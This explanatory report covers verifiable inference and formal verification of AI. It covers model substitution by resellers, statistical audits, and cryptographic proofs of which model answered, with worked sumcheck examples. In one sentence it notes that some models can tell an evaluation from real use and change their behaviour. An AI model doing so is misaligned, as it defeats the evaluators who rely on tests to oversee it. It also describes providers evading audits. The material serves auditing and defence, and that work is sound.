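# Verifiable inference and formal verification of AI systems: what is proven, what is expensive and what is still early

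## Which model ran, and how will it behave?

Verifiable inference and formal verification are two ways to get evidence about an AI system without taking its supplier's word for it. *Inference* means running a trained model on an input to get an output. *Verifiable inference* is any method that lets another party check which model ran, on what input and with what result. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property on every input the property covers. The two developed in separate fields and address different questions, but a supplier could call its model "verified" after using either.

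When a customer pays for a large language model through an online service, the customer's software sends a request containing the model's name and a prompt, and receives text back. The name is only a string in the request, as Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough*, and nothing in the exchange proves that the advertised model produced the answer. The request may also pass through several companies, since resellers and aggregators now sit between many customers and the machines that run the models.

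The firm cannot tell which weights the service used. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, define a model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists what a provider might run instead of the advertised model: a smaller one at busy times, a lower-precision copy, or the right model with some of its layers skipped. Each saves the provider money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this practice model substitution and note that the customer can usually only send inputs and look at outputs. Song argues that the text alone will not reveal occasional substitution.

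The input is also in doubt, because the model often receives more than the firm typed. The service may put its own hidden instructions in front. Song's list includes a cheaper set of hidden instructions and a conversation with its earlier turns cut off. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing requests and responses, describes how software along the route can also insert default settings or policy text.

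Many customers reach a provider through a router, an intermediary that offers several providers behind one address and could change a response on its way back. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains why encryption does not prevent this. The router ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange in plain text, and the customer cannot distinguish the provider's exact response from a substitute. Even if the router passes everything on unchanged, the customer cannot tell whether the provider stopped the answer early or returned a stored reply to a similar question.

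Even if the firm had perfect evidence that the named model received its exact prompt and that the reply arrived intact, it would not know whether the model will behave acceptably next week on a prompt nobody has tried. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that, conversely, adversarial testing gives evidence about behaviour but cannot verify that the service is running the model version the customer expects.

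A failed test refutes a claim about behaviour, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that no finite set of passed tests can prove that the claim holds everywhere. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some current models can also distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Testing is still necessary, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls it crucial for safety-critical systems, but these limits explain why some researchers also want proofs about behaviour.

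### How a network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple non-linear function f, so that its output is f(Ax + b). A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a pair of networks small enough to work through by hand. Both take two numbers, compute three intermediate values with ReLU, and combine these into one output. With the weights of the first network, the output is

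ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always sum to x₂, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. The network therefore computes exactly the larger of its two inputs.

Bollig's other network has the same structure but less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These outputs are close enough to the first network's that someone could confuse the two. But for (−10, −10), all three intermediate values are zero, so the network outputs only its final constant, 0.07, when the right answer is −10. The first three outputs were not enough to identify the weights or to predict what the network does on other inputs. Both problems also arise with a language model, which has billions of weights.

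### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on *tokens*, which are short chunks of text, often pieces of words. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a paper on billing, gives the example of "Damascus", which could be a single token or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"). Customers usually pay by the token and have no way to check which split the model used.

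Inference then has two stages. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next step. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the software saves some intermediate results for every past token in a KV cache so that it need not process the whole text again at each step. *Towards Green AI* (2026) explains that prefill consists mostly of multiplying matrices by matrices, while decoding consists mostly of multiplying matrices by a single list of numbers. A check that covers only the prompt leaves out decoding.

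At each step the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software can either always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The random draw normally starts from a number called a seed.

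Random sampling matters for checking because an odd-looking reply may have been drawn at random as promised, but a provider could also choose the draw to suit itself. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists the promised randomness among the things a customer cannot confirm, and adds that changing a single choice changes every later token.

Two common ways of making inference cheaper make it less clear what counts as "the same model". The first is *quantisation*, storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision. Rounding all the weights and constants in Bollig's untidy network to one decimal place lowers its output for (3, 2) from 3.049 to 2.88. In practice, providers go from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. The textbook chapter puts the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model at 26 gigabytes with 16 bits each, and at 4 bits they would need about a quarter of that. Quantisation is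 acceptable if the provider discloses it, but customers have reason to complain if the provider advertises a model with 16-bit weights and runs one with 4-bit weights.

The other is the *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the model's weights for each token. Certain layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, typically from 8 to more than 256 per layer according to *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026). A small gating network scores each expert, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores after softmax. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion, or about 4%, for any one token. This saving is part of the design, but a provider that quietly ran fewer experts than the design specifies would be serving a different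 function under the same name, even if the weight files were unchanged.

### The vocabulary of checking

In any inference check, the *prover* is the party that ran the model and must show that it did, and the *verifier* is the party that checks this claim. For the small firm, the online service is the prover, and the verifier might be a program on the firm's own laptop or an auditor it hires.

The verifier needs something fixed to check against. A *commitment* is a short published fingerprint that fixes one exact set of data, such as weights, without revealing it. If the service publishes the fingerprint of its weights in January, it cannot pass off other weights as the same ones in June. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds that the prover can later open a commitment at chosen positions, revealing a few values and proving that they belong to the fingerprint. A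 commitment does not identify the model the weights belong to. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute a plain fingerprint with the same procedure and compare. If they are secret, the fingerprint shows that the same weights ran each time, but tying them to a product name takes further evidence.

With a commitment in place, Solberg can write the whole claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, r is a seed that the server did not choose, and F is the exact procedure. The claim is that F produced the output y from W, x and r. Each of the firm's doubts about weights, input and output concerns a term in this equation.

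*Soundness* is the guarantee that a check does not accept a false statement. In cryptography it allows a negligible probability of error, so a service that ran a smaller model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof that it ran the large one. The standard is stricter for a formal verification tool, which must never report that a property holds when an exception exists. A sound tool could not certify that the output of Bollig's untidy network is always within 1 of the larger input, because the pair (−10, −10) is an exception.

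A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. With one, the firm could check that the committed weights produced its answer without learning anything about those weights. A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Solberg's main proof is not zero-knowledge and is meant for models whose weights are already public.

*Overhead* is the extra computation a check needs, as a multiple or percentage of the computation used to run the model normally. If an answer takes one second to compute and its proof takes another ten on the same machine, the overhead is tenfold.

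Proving how a model will behave starts with a *specification*, the exact statement of the property to be proved. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. The task is to decide whether every input that satisfies Φ gives an output that satisfies Ψ. For the untidy network described earlier, let Φ be "both inputs lie between 0 and 10" and Ψ be "the output is within 0.1 of the larger input". The tests (3, 2) and (4, 9) both pass, but (10, 0) gives 10.853, and one such counterexample is enough to show that the property is false.

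With a tolerance of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the property is true, and one can prove it without trying every pair. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so the square of possible inputs divides into a few regions, and within each region the error is a linear function of the inputs. A linear function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of a region, so computing the error at five points is enough. The largest is 0.853, which is within the tolerance. This small example of formal verification covers infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation.

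The most widely studied specification of this kind is local robustness. For an image classifier, it requires that every picture within a small distance ε of a given picture gets the same label. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether the label is correct. Bollig observes that it would be incredibly challenging to define mathematically when a picture represents a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. Besides robustness, people can also specify that a network that assigns credit must not take sensitive features of the applicant into account.

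### What each approach asks the checker to trust

Three of the four approaches concern which model ran. Cryptographic proof requires the least trust in other people. Solberg says its guarantee rests only on cryptographic assumptions. Anyone can check the proof at any later time without the weights, but the verifier's program still has to be correct.

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that isolates a computation from the machine's operator. The hardware signs a statement about the code and data loaded there. The firm needs to trust the service less, but it has to trust the chip's maker. According to Song, that includes trusting the maker's root keys (which give the signatures their authority), its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing. *NanoZK* (2026) accordingly rates trusted hardware's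 protection of a computation's integrity as partial.

Recomputation needs someone who can run the model again. That person often needs the weights, the full input and the seed, and Song objects that the customer of a secret model never has all three. Xia and colleagues note that schemes in which several providers run the same job need only one honest provider, and that statistical checks take less computation but give weaker guarantees.

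Formal verification is the only one of the four that concerns inputs nobody has tried, and its requirements are different in kind. The specification has to capture what people care about, and the mathematics has to match how the computer runs the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers run networks with finite-precision numbers. The two can give different results very close to the boundary of a property.

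| Approach | What it shows | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights, run by a stated procedure on a stated input, gave this output | Cryptographic assumptions and the verifier's program |
| Hardware attestation | A particular chip loaded this code and this data in isolation from its operator | The chip's maker, its keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attack |
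| Recomputation and statistical checks | A second run, or a comparison of traces or outputs, agrees with what the provider reported | Whoever does the second run or supplies the reference, and for statistical checks the error rate |
| Formal verification | A network meets a written property on every input in a range | The specification, the tool, and the match between the mathematics and the running system |

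## Who asks for these checks, and what would satisfy them?

Five groups have reasons to want evidence about which model ran: buyers of hosted models, outside evaluators, AI laboratories guarding their own servers, regulators, and states considering an agreement on AI. The buyers' case has the most data behind it because researchers have tested commercial services and counted how many do not match the model they advertise.

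### How often services swap models

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls shadow APIs. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. A shadow API resells access to a commercial model such as GPT-5, often at a discount or in countries where the maker does not sell it, and does not document where it sends the requests. Starting from papers at two 2024 research conferences, the team found 92 projects whose public code used a language model's API, 21 of which used at least one reseller. The team then searched other public code for the resellers' addresses and found 17 resellers and 187 research papers that used them. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers.

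The team then tested eight models from each of three resellers, or 24 *endpoints* (one model offered by one service). They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to send each endpoint a set of questions and compare the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched another model better than the advertised one. The model sold as GPT-5 by two of the resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open model with only nine billion parameters.

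To measure the tool's errors, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised models 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce fewer than one failure on average, so false alarms are a poor explanation for eleven. Cost-cutting does not explain all eleven either, because one reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like the full GPT-4o and another's GPT-5 mini looked like GPT-5.

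A model could match the expected fingerprint and still answer badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Changed settings or hidden instructions may explain the gap, but nobody outside the resellers can tell.

Established companies have failed tests too. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered in summer 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven endpoints produced text that differed statistically from the output of Meta's weights, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that would alter the output. Together used quantisation, and Fireworks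 reused stored answers to similar questions. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed.

These eleven failures don't prove that the providers swapped models, because lower-precision weights, a hidden watermark or a badly implemented sampling setting would produce the same result. Some of the differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did.

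*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, sorted 36 endpoints for two open models on OpenRouter, a large router, using the providers' documentation and a short test. Ten ran weights quantised to 4 bits, added their own instructions or ignored the customer's sampling settings. Some of the providers had disclosed this, so not all ten were secret changes, and the extent of undisclosed quantisation remains unknown.

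### How a black-box test works

A black-box test uses only the prompts and replies that any customer can see. Because replies are sampled randomly, comparing one with another proves little, so the tester compares sets of replies.

In the method of Gao and colleagues, the tester sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The tester then calculates a distance D:

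D = (average similarity among trusted replies) + (average similarity among suspect replies) − 2 × (average similarity between a trusted and a suspect reply)

Suppose the prompt is a request for a colour and each reply is a single token. The trusted copy returns "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, and the suspect service returns "blue" 40% of the time and "red" 60%. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two suspect replies match with probability 0.52, and one of each matches with probability 0.46. D is then 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If both returned each colour with the same probability, D would be zero.

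With a limited number of replies, D is rarely zero even for an honest service. To find out how large D gets by chance, the tester draws two batches from the trusted copy, calculates D, and repeats this a thousand times. A service fails if its D is larger than, say, 95% of those values.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models. It always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version only 75% of the time. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

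A tester can't run the weights of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, but can use the maker's official service as the trusted copy when checking a reseller. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that repeatedly asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced. The paper reports high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, in which the reseller replaced the advertised model on every request.

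### Where black-box tests fail

A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is much harder to catch. If the suspect service in the colour example used the other model for a tenth of its replies, it would answer "blue" 67% of the time instead of 70%. D depends on the square of the difference, so it would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018, too small to distinguish from chance variation.

Honest providers also differ, for instance in *temperature*, a number by which the software divides the model's scores before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example would give about 87%, 12% and 2% instead of 67%, 24% and 9%. A tester needs a looser threshold to avoid accusing honest providers because of such differences. When TokenRhythm loosened the threshold for this reason, its adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the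 10% swaps with 200 requests.

*API-TAIL* avoids part of this problem by examining replies one at a time. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how improbable each reply is under that model. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift the results for all replies together, so the tester picks the temperature that makes the batch look most typical. A substitute model's replies often remain atypical after this adjustment, so the tester counts the replies that fall more than three standard deviations from what the advertised model would normally produce, and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

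With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, this method flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of replies came from a substitute model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. In one of the other combinations, Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced the newer Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary settings. The method never detected the swap when 10% of replies came from the older model, and detected it only 7% of the time when a quarter did. Customers therefore cannot rely on this test to detect a provider secretly serving an older version of a model. The test also requires the model's weights, so it cannot be used on closed models.

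Miao and colleagues point out that a reseller can also read incoming prompts, recognise those that look like an audit, such as repeated requests to pick a colour, and send only those to the real model. Changed settings also made their test reject some endpoints that were running the right model. Cai and colleagues, who studied quantised, smaller and outdated substitutes in 2025, had already shown that simple comparisons of output can fail because honest services vary too.

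*AgentProv* (2026) fingerprints a model by the software tools it calls in a given situation, rather than by the text it writes. The test told apart the model versions in all 630 pairs in its evaluation. This result applies to complete swaps and does not show how well the test would detect a provider that swaps one request in ten.

When most providers are honest, many of a test's accusations can be wrong even if its error rate is decent. On the six endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up, Gao and colleagues' test flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. If providers were cheating on ten of 100 endpoints, a test with those rates would flag about eight of those ten, along with about four honest ones. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to investigate, but hardly enough for a customer to demand a refund. A pass covers only the period of the test.

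### Who else reads the prompt

Many buyers care at least as much about who keeps a copy of their prompts. In November 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the results of a test in which the security company Dragos planted canary tokens in two million AI prompts. A canary token is bait, such as a login key or web address that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The bait included working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt had its own bait, so when someone tried a key, Dragos knew which prompt they had read.

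Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tested some of the stolen keys within hours. Moore also reports that services ignored "zero data retention" settings, under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts and replies after answering.

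OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some because the researchers had flagged them and others as a precaution. Losing the label did not in itself remove an endpoint from the platform. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it would run similar tests continuously. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

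Some of the failures happened without an attacker. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax admitted its security system had saved links from prompts and later opened them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. The software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks had kept its data despite a contract that prohibited it.

A proof that the right model answered would not have prevented any of this, because a machine can run the right model correctly and still copy the prompt. Canaries reveal only the copies that someone uses, so a provider that stored every prompt but never used the canaries would pass. Kang's group is working on a stricter check, a proof that the serving software cannot retain the data.

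### Evaluators and laboratories

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and need to know that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic names this as a use for FlashProve, its prototype for proving which committed model produced a reply. The reseller study shows how a mismatch can distort a safety result. An attack that reverses the characters of a harmful request reached a harmfulness score of 0.90 against Gemini 2.5 Flash through the official API, but only about 0.67 through the resellers. An evaluator who used a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was.

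*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only the interface that users see, and have to check afterwards without access to internal logs. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a laboratory that kept a copy could train its next model on them.

A laboratory could recognise an evaluator's account and serve it a special model, with a valid proof attached to every answer. This would deceive the evaluator without the laboratory having to fool a statistical test. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that ordinary customers' answers come from the same committed weights as the test answers.

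Laboratories also have reason to check their own systems, because an intruder, or an employee with too much access, could alter replies or replace the model on some machines. Constantin lists tampering by an attacker among the problems FlashProve addresses. A laboratory can check for tampering by rerunning some requests, since it already holds the weights. Keeping the weights secret becomes important when it has to convince someone else, which is why zero-knowledge proofs appeal to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

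### Regulators and states

Anthropic also suggests that regulators could check whether a provider's chips were running approved models. The main rules based on computing power do not require this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three of them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ operations. Britain's emerging code has no legal force. All three base their obligations on training and do not address inference.

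Ansari also rates how ready the technology is. The taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and draws on documentation from four commercial vendors. The scale has four levels:

1. Currently deployable: a major provider already has the underlying technology in production.
2. Near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up.
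3. Requires research and development: important parts are missing, and supplying them would take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms have commercial technology behind them today. The top rating means only that a vendor sells a usable component, not that a regulator could rely on the result. Ansari finds that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capability. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was more pessimistic about the other two, both verification mechanisms.

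The problem is hardest for states considering an agreement. They might have to check each other's data centres, for example under proposals that would allow a centre to run models but not train them. Ansari notes that an agreement could create shared certification bodies, which no country can build alone. But Ansari considers none of the mechanisms in the taxonomy adequate when a highly capable state is running the model. Such a state could tamper with its own chips or hide some of them.

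### What each group would need

The groups have published few exact requirements, so those in the table are inferred from what each group wants to find out and whom it has reason to suspect.

| Group | Delay it can tolerate | What must stay secret | Cheat it has to catch | Answers to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Days for a billing dispute; seconds if software acts on the answer at once | The buyer's prompts, and the weights of closed models | A provider or reseller saving money on part of the traffic, perhaps while recognising tests | A random sample for billing; every answer where one wrong answer does serious harm |
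| Evaluators | Days or weeks | Test questions and weights | A laboratory that knows who is testing it | Every test answer, plus a sample of ordinary traffic |
| Laboratories | Minutes, if the aim is to stop an attack | Weights and customers' prompts, from everyone outside | An intruder or insider who controls some of the servers | An unpredictable sample from every server |
| Regulators | Weeks | Weights and customers' prompts | A company that can prepare for an inspection | A sample from all the chips that the rules cover |
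| States | Days or weeks | Weights, prompts and what the other side uses its models for | A government that can alter hardware and hide it | All declared computing capacity, plus some evidence about undeclared machines |

A buyer with a billing complaint is the easiest to satisfy. A statistical test that takes little compute, followed by a stronger check on a few replies, might be enough. Evaluators and regulators can wait for evidence, so a slow proof may suit them, but they need one they can check without access to the weights.

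It is less clear how much anyone will pay for these checks. OpenRouter now requires assurances and validation before an endpoint can regain its zero-retention label. That rule has commercial consequences, but it covers data handling, not model identity. Anthropic has invested enough in FlashProve to build and release a working prototype, which it describes as "intermediate progress". Zhang and colleagues note that independent sites that test for model substitution have also appeared. Kang argues that the lack of verification is holding back demand for inference. Yet the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study had strong professional reasons to care which model they were using, and many still went to resellers that could not show which one they were serving.

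## Cryptographic proof: showing that a committed model gave the answer

A company that keeps its model secret cannot show a customer the weights that produced an answer, and its word is not evidence. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) proposes that the provider publish one commitment to its weights and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer.

A customer and a regulator can both check the same file without trusting a chip maker or a second provider, because tampering with a chip doesn't make it easier to prove a false result. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) describes the field's ambition as letting a mobile phone monitor a supercomputer that may be malicious. Strictly speaking, the systems for language models produce what cryptographers call arguments, which means that a convincing "proof" of a false statement may exist,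 but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Turning the network into arithmetic

The provider first commits to the weights, often with a *Merkle tree*. It applies a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable string, to each block of weights. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one string remains. Changing any weight changes the final string. To reveal one block later, the provider sends that block and the few neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the final string.

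What a model computes depends on its weights and on other constants, such as the tables for non-linear functions. In Solberg's design, a public registry also lists a fingerprint of each of these other constants. The verifier must never take them from the server, because a server that chose the tables could change what the model computes.

Next, the provider needs a version of the model that works in a *finite field*. The simplest finite fields consist of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 97, for instance, 60 + 50 is 13. Division by any number except zero is also possible.

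Models normally run on floating-point numbers, and the last digits of a floating-point sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. The provider therefore replaces the model with one that uses only integers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rounds every weight to a whole number between −127 and 127 and keeps track of scale with powers of two. The proof covers this integer model, so the service has to run that model for customers too. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the integer model and the original agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time.

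A cheating prover can also exploit remainders. Suppose the model has to divide 50 by 4 and round to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The prover can show that c is the right answer by proving that 50 + 2 − 4c is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The correct answer, 13, gives 0. But modulo 97, the answer 37 also passes, because 52 − 148 is −96, which has the same remainder as 1. Requiring c to be at most 24 rules out the false answers. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum inside the model can reach a quarter of that, so every operation in the design has limits like this.

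The provider then runs the integer model and keeps every intermediate value. Cryptographers call these values the *witness*. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's witness for this 32-billion-parameter model contains about 600 billion numbers. A customer who received all of them could check each step, but would learn the weights and do as much work as the provider. The remaining steps are designed to avoid both problems.

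### A sumcheck by hand

To compute each entry of a matrix product, the model multiplies the numbers in a row by the numbers in a column and adds up the results. *Sumcheck*, a protocol invented by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, lets a verifier check the sum of a very long list by evaluating a polynomial at a single point.

Take the list 0, 1, 2, 6, whose total is 9. The polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + x₂

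reproduces the list when each variable is 0 or 1: g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 6. It also has values at points such as (5, 3) that do not correspond to any entry in the list, and the verifier makes use of them. All the arithmetic below is modulo 97.

1. The prover claims that the total is 9. It leaves x₁ as an unknown X, adds up over x₂, and sends g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 7X + 1.
2. The verifier checks that the values of 7X + 1 at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 9, which they do, since 1 + 8 = 9. It then picks a random challenge, say 5, and calculates 7 × 5 + 1 = 36. The prover now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 36.
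3. The prover sends g(5,X) = 16X + 10.
4. The verifier checks that 10 + 26 = 36, picks another random challenge, say 3, and calculates 16 × 3 + 10 = 58.
5. The verifier calculates g(5,3) = 10 + 45 + 3 = 58. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims a total of 10. The true line, 7X + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover sends another, such as 8X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 10. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, and these two agree at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0 as the challenge, the prover is left with a true claim and can finish honestly. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 41 instead of the correct 36. The prover can continue with 21X + 10, which passes the next check because 10 + 31 = 41, but this line agrees with the true one, 16X + 10, only at X = 0. With the challenge 3, the false line gives 73, but the verifier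 calculates g(5,3) = 58 and rejects the claim.

The prover has a one in 97 chance of escaping detection in each round, or just over 2% in total. More generally, MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove that a false total passes with probability at most md/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any one variable, and |F| is the number of elements in the field. In the example, this bound is 2 × 1/97. Solberg draws these challenges from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which would reduce the chance of escaping detection in the example to about one in 10³⁷.

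For four numbers, this is more work than adding them up. But each extra variable doubles the length of the list and adds only one round, so 30 rounds are enough for a list of about a billion numbers. In an example from MIT, a prover that starts lying in the second round passes every check except the final evaluation.

### From one sum to a whole network

The verifier still has to evaluate the polynomial at the end, and for a neural network that polynomial depends on the weights. A small example shows how the protocol handles this. Multiplying the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4) gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. The polynomial 1 + X represents the row, since it equals 1 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1, and 3 + X represents the column in the same way. A sumcheck on their product, with the challenge 5, ends with the claim that (1 + 5)(3 + 5) = 48. The prover can support this by claiming separately that the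 row's polynomial equals 6 at X = 5 and that the column's equals 8.

If the row is a layer's input and the column contains weights, the verifier can check the claim about the column against the weight commitment and pass the claim about the row back to the previous layer. The same method works for whole matrices, because a single random point tests all the entries of the product at once. Proving a product this way can take much less work than computing it. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the extra work of the sumcheck grows with the number of entries in the two matrices, which is two million here.

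The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, chains these steps from the output back to the input. It begins with a claim about the network's output. One or more sumchecks turn this into a claim about the last layer's weights and another about that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The verifier repeats this for every layer without computing the middle layers itself, and ends with claims about the weights and one claim about the prompt, which it already knows.

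According to the ZKDL Camp lecture notes, the verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but only with a power of the logarithm of the total number of operations. The chance of accepting a false claim also grows with the number of layers, but using a large field keeps it small.

The prompt is part of the claim being proven, so hidden instructions are a problem for the provider. Solberg's verifier needs the full sequence of tokens, including any the service put before the customer's text. A proof for a longer, secret prompt would prove a different statement, and the verifier would reject it.

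### Looking up what arithmetic cannot express

Sumcheck works well for sums and products, but ReLU, the exponentials in softmax, and rounding are neither. For these, the prover uses a table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, and shows that each input-output pair in the witness appears in the table. *NanoZK* uses tables of 65,536 rows, and its table for the exponentials in softmax covers inputs from −8 to 8. After the prover has committed to its values, the verifier picks a random β so that each pair (u, v) can be treated as one number, u + βv.

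Solberg's system compares the witness with the table by a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the model used 2, 2 and 5. The prover reports that it used the three entries zero, two and one times, and the verifier tests the equation

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5)

at a random Z. If the model had used 7, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7), which the right side cannot produce, and the two sides would differ for almost every Z. The prover uses a GKR chain to show that it added up the fractions correctly.

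Modulo 97, a prover could also hide a wrong value by using it exactly 97 times, because adding 1/(Z − 7) to itself 97 times gives zero. Solberg's longest proofs contain about 700 billion lookups, far more than the prime of 2.1 billion. To prevent this attack, the system divides the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

Lookups also show that the service picked the right token. With greedy decoding, the prover subtracts every other token's score from the chosen token's score and looks up each difference in a table without negative numbers. If another token had a higher score, the difference would be negative and so missing from the table. Each token of the reply takes 152,064 lookups, one for each token in the vocabulary. When the service samples at random, the seed is a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the settings and a random number from the customer, so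 the service cannot simply pick a seed that suits it.

### Opening the commitments

After the sumchecks, the verifier is left with claims that the polynomial for a weight matrix has a certain value at a random point. A *polynomial commitment* lets the prover prove such a value without handing over all the data.

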